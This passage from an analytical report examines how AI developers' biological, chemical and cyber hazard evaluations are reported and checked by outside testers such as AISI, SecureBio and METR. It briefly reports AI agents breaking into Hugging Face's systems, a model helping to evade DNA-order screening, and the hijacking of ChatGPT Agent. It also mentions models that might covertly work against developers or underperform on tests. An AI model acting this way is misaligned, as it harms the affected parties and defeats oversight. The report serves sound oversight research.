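The exercise in which biologists designed a defence against an imaginary crop disease gives some evidence against the CB-2 judgement. The best team without a specialist outscored one of the two specialist teams on every measure, and seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that the non-specialists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, and Anthropic agreed. These results do not contradict the CB-2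 judgement, because the task was defensive, took place on paper and did not require beating the best specialists in the world. But Anthropic did not explain how well the non-specialists would have had to do to change its judgement.

Outside reviewers who examined the card that month agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably lacks CB-2 ability. They objected mainly that the judgement relied on subjective ratings from perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemistry. This objection is statistically sound, because even if none of ten experts gives a model a 4, as many as 26% of similar experts might still do so.

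The reviewers also suspected that the RNA test understated the model's ability. The model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, while people had two to three hours. Using token prices and specialists' pay, the reviewers estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. They also asked for scores at several budgets, which would show whether the model had reached its limit. The cost comparison reveals little about that.

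The card contains relevant evidence that the reviewers did not discuss. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure when Anthropic gave it an older model's attempts, more time and twice as many tokens, so its standard score was not the best it could do. Because Anthropic changed all three conditions together, a reader can't tell which of them helped.

The reviewers' most serious complaint was that Anthropic had not published an independent assessment of its chemical and biological evidence. Outsiders helped produce that evidence, with Dyno Therapeutics grading the RNA results, for example, but producing evidence is different from judging whether it supports a conclusion. METR (2026) did judge another part of Anthropic's work, the section on automated AI research in its February risk report. It found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the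 public version.

Another weakness is that the experts used an earlier version of the model, without safeguards. Anthropic suspects that the model's scientific weaknesses were worse in that version, so the experts may have tested a model less capable at science than the one Anthropic released. Those weaknesses are the main argument that Mythos 5.1 lacks CB-2 ability. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute recorded that the final round of safety tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the released version.

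Anthropic addresses some of these concerns in the card. It saw similar weaknesses in the final model, acknowledged that the difference between versions modestly reduced its confidence, and said it was working on the problem for future tests. It also restricted access to the model's more sensitive biology skills, as it had for Mythos 5. This restriction reduces the harm a mistaken judgement could do, but it doesn't add evidence that the judgement is correct.

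Anthropic's conclusion is plausible, and the company explains its reasons fairly well in the card. But the card doesn't specify what results would have led to the opposite conclusion. Anthropic could have stated beforehand, for example, that it would treat the model as CB-2 if two experts gave it a 4, or if non-specialists matched specialists in several exercises.

### What safety frameworks require developers to measure

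Developers can leave such gaps partly because their own policies allow it. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues) graded twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

The part most relevant to measurement, risk analysis and evaluation, covers how much risk a company will accept, which measurable signs would show that a model exceeds it, and which safeguards must then be in place. The median score was 17%. Every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would accept, often because the company used words such as "severe" without giving measurable conditions for them.

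Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practices found anywhere in the twelve policies. It would score 75% on governance, which includes audits and board oversight, but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, the lowest of the four areas. Companies could therefore fix much of their governance by copying one another, but they had fewer good examples of risk analysis and evaluation to copy.

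These grades apply to written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. The grading criteria came from earlier work by some of the same researchers, and it is debatable how much of nuclear safety practice suits a field this young. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its score is out of date, but the new version names no tests and is therefore unlikely to score much better on measurement.

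### What has to stay secret

Developers have good reasons to withhold some details. A correct answer to a question about weapons may be dangerous, and revealing which step a model helps with most could direct an attacker to it. Published questions can end up in training data and spoil the test. Elicitation methods may be commercially valuable or help attackers draw out more of a model's capabilities. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that full test transcripts could reveal hazardous information. It suggests that companies remove sensitive material that is not central to the results, or restrict who can read the riskiest reports.

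Most of what is missing from system cards is not of this kind.

| Detail | Reason to withhold it | What a developer could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Hazardous content, leaks into training data | One typical question with the dangerous specifics removed |
| Prompts and custom software | Commercial value, use to attackers | Tools, attempts and token limits, with an outside body vouching for the rest |
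| Numbers of questions, runs and experts | None in most cases | The exact numbers |
| Human baselines | None in most cases | Who took part, under what conditions, and their scores |
| Result that would have changed the decision | Possible loss of flexibility | A provisional set of results, fixed in advance |

Developers and outside testers already publish many of these details without revealing anything dangerous. OpenAI printed a partly redacted question from its GPT-4 trial in 2024. For GPT-5.5, SecureBio published the dates of its access, whether filters were on, and how the model compared with experts. It also disclosed that it had not systematically tested whether a determined user could get past the safeguards. Including such details need not make reports much longer. A developer can meet many of the STREAM criteria in a few sentences, and Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 already runs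 to more than 200 pages.

The last row of the table is the most contentious. A company can reasonably object that no fixed score captures all the evidence, and that a rule written in advance may look wrong once the results are in. Reed and colleagues accept this and ask only for an indicative set of results, which the company could reinterpret as new information emerged. This seems a fair compromise, because readers would at least know when a company had changed its mind after seeing the scores.

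If the plan itself is sensitive, the company can keep it secret and still prove later that the plan didn't change. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests, includes this option. Before testing, the company runs the plan through a hash function, which turns any document into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. An auditor who later receives the plan can detect changes by repeating the calculation, because changing even one word would produce a different string. The company should add random text to the plan before hashing it, or outsiders could guess a short plan by trying likely thresholds until one produced the published string.

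A hash can't show that the plan was sensible, or that the company reported every test it ran. *Evaluation Cards* therefore also asks developers to disclose whether they tested earlier versions of a model without reporting the results, and how they deal with the risk of selective reporting. Readers would still have to trust the answers unless someone with access to the company's records could check them.

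## What outside testers have been able to check

Outsiders can check a company's hazard assessment in four ways, and each can catch different mistakes.

- Reading the evidence: a reviewer studies the company's report, perhaps with unpublished material, and judges whether the conclusion follows. This can expose a weak argument, but the reviewer has to assume that the company ran its tests properly.
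- Rerunning the tests: an outsider gives the same questions to the same model. This can expose errors in running or scoring a test, but not a badly chosen one.
- Running separate tests: an outsider writes new tasks and decides how to draw out the model's ability. This can expose a badly chosen test or weak elicitation.
- Observing from inside: an evaluator works at the company with access to its records and staff. This can expose results that the company left out of its public account.

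Outside testers can be much more likely to catch a dangerous ability that a company missed if they write their own tests instead of rerunning the company's. Suppose the company's tests would miss the ability 30% of the time because they cover the wrong skills. When that happens, an outsider who reruns them will usually miss it too. If the outsider's own tests also have a 30% chance of missing it, and the two sets of tests fail for unrelated reasons, both will miss it only 9% of the time. In practice the figure would be between 9% and 30%, because test designers tend to share assumptions about which skills matter.

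Outsiders have mostly checked biological and cyber abilities by running separate tests. Inside access is newer, and evaluators have used it mainly to study other risks.

### Government testing since 2023

Government testing began with a voluntary agreement at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Leading developers promised to work with governments on testing new models before release, but the agreement did not settle how early testers would get a model, which versions they would receive or what they could publish. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI), at the same time.

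UK AISI soon published results from its tests of leading models' cyber, chemical and biological abilities, their skill as agents and the strength of their safeguards. But Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies had still not given the institute access to models before release.

Nonprofits had similar trouble. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes METR's early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots and calls for formal arrangements with guaranteed access. METR was part of the Alignment Research Center when the center tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023. The center concluded that it would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning to make a reliable judgement.

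Access improved in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST. The American and British institutes then jointly tested two models before release. In October they tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet for biological, cyber and software skills, and tried to get past its safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes their December tests of o1, which covered the same three kinds of skill.

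On one set of 40 public cybersecurity puzzles, o1 solved 45% and the best comparison model 35%, a lead of four puzzles. Even if o1 solved every puzzle the other model did, chance alone would produce a lead that lopsided about one time in eight. Both institutes presented their findings as preliminary, listed things still to try, and did not judge whether either model was safe to release.

OpenAI mentioned the institutes' tests in its system card for o1 but left out the results. These appeared about two weeks after the model's release, in a technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024). The report covers "a version" of o1, so some results may not apply to the model the public was using.

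These tests were still an advance on 2023. Two governments had used their own methods on unreleased models and published enough detail for others to examine. Outside testing also became more routine. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI listed both institutes and three private testers for o3, and said that testers had received early versions as well as the final release candidates. OpenAI also arranged outside tests of GPT-5's cyberattack skills and its ability to plan laboratory work.

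The institutes also began looking for weaknesses in finished products. In July 2025 the American institute, by then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. CAISI first thought attackers couldn't exploit them, but it then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent and took control about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). This kind of result is easy to verify because the company can repeat the attack and see whether a fix stops it. It shows how secure the product is, but not how much the underlying model could help an attacker.

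By 2026 AISI had built simulated company networks, and its results with Claude Mythos Preview and later models are some of the best public evidence on cyber ability. AISI designed the networks and set the token limits itself, so its tests were separate from the companies' own. The British and American institutes also jointly tested Kimi K3 before its Chinese developer published the weights. The institutes have published less detail about biology and chemistry, where governments can use secret material but can't easily show the public how they used it.

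### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra is a good example of what a private tester could do by late 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI provided access on 26 October, and SecureBio delivered preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November and sent its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published its summary on 2 December.

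All the versions used the same underlying model but had different safeguards:

- One had OpenAI's biological filters turned off but kept the refusals that OpenAI had trained into the model.
- A "railfree" version had neither filters nor trained refusals.
- Others had the full set of safeguards that the public would get.

SecureBio could therefore test the model's ability separately from each layer of protection. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

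The version without filters scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), about three points above GPT-6 Astra. That gain is about one standard error on a test with 322 questions, so it is weak evidence of improvement. The model also scored about 61% on a new edition of the test that SecureBio had made harder to pass by shortcuts, which suggests that shortcuts had not greatly inflated the original score. The model improved slightly on questions about human pathogens and did worse on molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge.

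SecureBio also gave the railfree version longer tasks. One required the model to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them. The rebuilt tools achieved 78% to 107% of the published performance, so some beat the originals. Another task tested whether the model could evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. The model scored 69.8%, compared with 72.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

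The most important finding was that, with the filters off, the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1% of the requests in the screening test, while earlier models had refused them all. It sometimes substituted harmless material before helping, but SecureBio warned that such help could carry over to dangerous material. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards blocked every request throughout.

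As far as the test can show, the ordinary product therefore never exposed the public to this weakness. It still mattered, because an attacker might find a way past the filters, and OpenAI turns some of them off for trusted users. SecureBio found the weakness in its first four days of testing, and OpenAI fixed it before release. OpenAI might have found it anyway, but the case shows that outside testing can change a model when the results arrive early enough.

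It is less clear how general the repair was. OpenAI's updated version passed the same test that had revealed the fault, but a model can learn to refuse one kind of request without handling related ones more safely. SecureBio would have needed requests new to both OpenAI and the model to measure how far the repair extended.

The assessment also leaves OpenAI's main biological judgement largely unchecked. SecureBio confirmed that the model far outperforms most experts on knowledge of the subjects tested, which is consistent with OpenAI's decision to treat such models as able to help novices. But SecureBio did not measure how much novices gain in a laboratory, or rerun the private tests that OpenAI uses to judge whether a model could help experts create new threats.

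### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stronger outside assessment. The same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". The two companies then made very different arrangements.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly challenge without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that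 it can't publish all its safety evidence, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and report their conclusions.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table sets out what evaluators at the two companies are to study and what they can publish.

| Evaluator | Subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessment, with employee-like access | No approval needed, narrow redactions |
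| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports, with confidential details redacted |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Independent report, with confidential details redacted |
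| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of the company's own tests of model behaviour | Report with redactions, nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Findings as work progresses, mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The details of Apollo's terms with OpenAI affect what it can publish. Zvi quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

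Transluce has six weeks from early December for its pilot assessment with OpenAI. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. It can also take disputes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will receive the full report. That protects against a manager burying a finding, but the public still has to rely on the committee to act.

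Transluce does not consider its access comparable to an employee's, and several critics agree. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to interview staff. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what an outsider has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

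More time on site would also help outside testers get through the large amount of material. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes how three outside researchers investigated the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI gave them two days on site at first and six in total. They had so many records to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers.

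OpenAI's four assessments cover whether models misbehave and whether the company would notice. None examines OpenAI's evidence on biological, chemical or cyber ability, which is the larger gap for weapons and cyberattacks. The assessments are indirectly relevant to hazard tests, since a model that deceives its developer could also underperform on those tests.

SecureBio is examining that kind of evidence at Anthropic, after a pilot review of the previous risk report. But it has the lowest of three levels of access and needs permission to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review. That would directly answer critics who wanted an independent judgement of the company's chemical and biological conclusions.

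### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's work on another part of the same August risk report shows what outside testers can find with inside access. Its finding was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, not about biological, chemical or cyber hazards.

In the public version of the report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic suspected that this was an overestimate, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

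METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

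A reader of the public report could not have discovered this. Because 1.97 is less than 2, the public wording could be accurate and still give the wrong impression. METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees, whereas its earlier reviews had depended more on what Anthropic chose to put in a report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), for example, criticised the February report for relying on a staff survey, because such surveys rarely give well-calibrated answers. METR could find a weak argument by reading a report, but it needed internal data to check the argument against the facts.

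The terms of outside reviews have varied. Anthropic shared an unredacted draft and other material for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed that review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

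Redaction was a much bigger problem in November. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

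That is a reasonable defence for this subject, but it requires readers to trust METR's judgement. METR could, however, state its main conclusions freely, and it lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The same arrangement would suit biology, where some evidence is too dangerous to publish. Only a similar investigation of Anthropic's chemical and biological chapter could establish whether it has the same fault.

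### What the law requires

European law comes closest to requiring outside tests. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission published the Code of Practice in July 2025 as one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

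The Code's safety chapter requires developers to assess risks that include chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. They must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or they have looked for suitable evaluators and found none. Both exceptions are sensible, but they leave room for dispute, especially in a field with few qualified testers. The Code also lets companies publish only summaries, so regulators may see much more than the public does.

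California's law, which took effect in January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risks and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer can comply without hiring any outside tester, as long as it discloses that. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision.

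New York passed a similar law, due to take effect in January 2027, which gives companies 72 hours to report serious safety incidents. It doesn't require outside tests either. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent assessments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the pledge is voluntary.

These laws could still improve measurement indirectly. A ban on misleading statements gives a company a reason to match its public summary to its private estimate. But prosecutors would find it hard to disprove a vague phrase such as "significant uplift", so the ban has more force when a company commits to definite numbers. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, but ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a case about losing control of AI agents, not about errors in weapons tests.

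### Security, cost and dependence

Companies have a legitimate worry about security, because attackers would like to steal a model without safeguards, and every outside organisation with access to one is another place to steal it from. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents. Attackers had taken a key that gave access to public models, and had later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Having testers work on the company's premises and hardware reduces the risk of theft, but it also gives the company more control over what the testers can see and do.

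Money is probably less of an obstacle than it was. METR secured commitments of about $71 million in six months, more than 35 times the cost of Active Site's laboratory trial. But METR intends to spend the money mostly on autonomous abilities, monitoring and incidents. Biological testing also needs virologists, laboratories and volunteers, which are harder to find quickly than computing power.

The most difficult problem is that testers depend on the companies. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, and Transluce is taking none for its pilot. Both still need the companies for access, and METR also receives free use of their models. A tester that expects to be invited back has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to. The companies also choose their testers. Zvi notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.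 Goodfire turned the idea down, but such interest would raise doubts about an assessor's independence.

METR's November finding is some evidence that testers can criticise companies they depend on, as is its earlier judgement that Anthropic's February report did not support its own conclusion. Nobody can observe how many tests never happened because a company declined them, or how many findings testers softened. Rules that guarantee access would help with both problems, because a company could no longer cut off a tester over unfavourable findings.

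### What full replication would take

An outsider might, for example, try to replicate OpenAI's judgement, based on four tests, that GPT-6 Astra falls short of the company's Critical level in biology.

The outsider would need the exact model that OpenAI released, the version with safeguards off, the private questions, the scoring software and the records of earlier runs. With these, it could rerun the four tests in days and check that OpenAI had reported every result. It would then have to try to beat OpenAI's scores using other prompts, better tools and larger budgets, which might take weeks.

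The outsider would then need new tests of the same skills, ideally based on laboratory measurements the company had never seen. A government institute could keep the questions from the company and run the tests on its premises, so that the model never left the building. Finally, specialists would have to attempt harmless research projects with and without the model, because the threshold concerns what experts could achieve with its help. No one has yet published a controlled trial of that kind.

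The last step takes too long to finish before a release, so the outsider could replicate only the automated tests for each new model and run human trials on the separate schedule that Righetti proposes. The outsider would also need an agreement in advance that it could publish the result, whatever it was.

Cyber ability is much closer to this standard. AISI has its own networks, independent researchers have published mechanically graded tests, and the whole process can be done in days. But nobody outside OpenAI is known to have repeated the browser and operating system attacks that led the company to rate Astra Critical. In biology, outsiders have run good separate tests of knowledge and some computer-based skills, but have not replicated a developer's overall conclusion. In chemistry, the companies have published so few results that an outsider would have to design most of the assessment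 from scratch.
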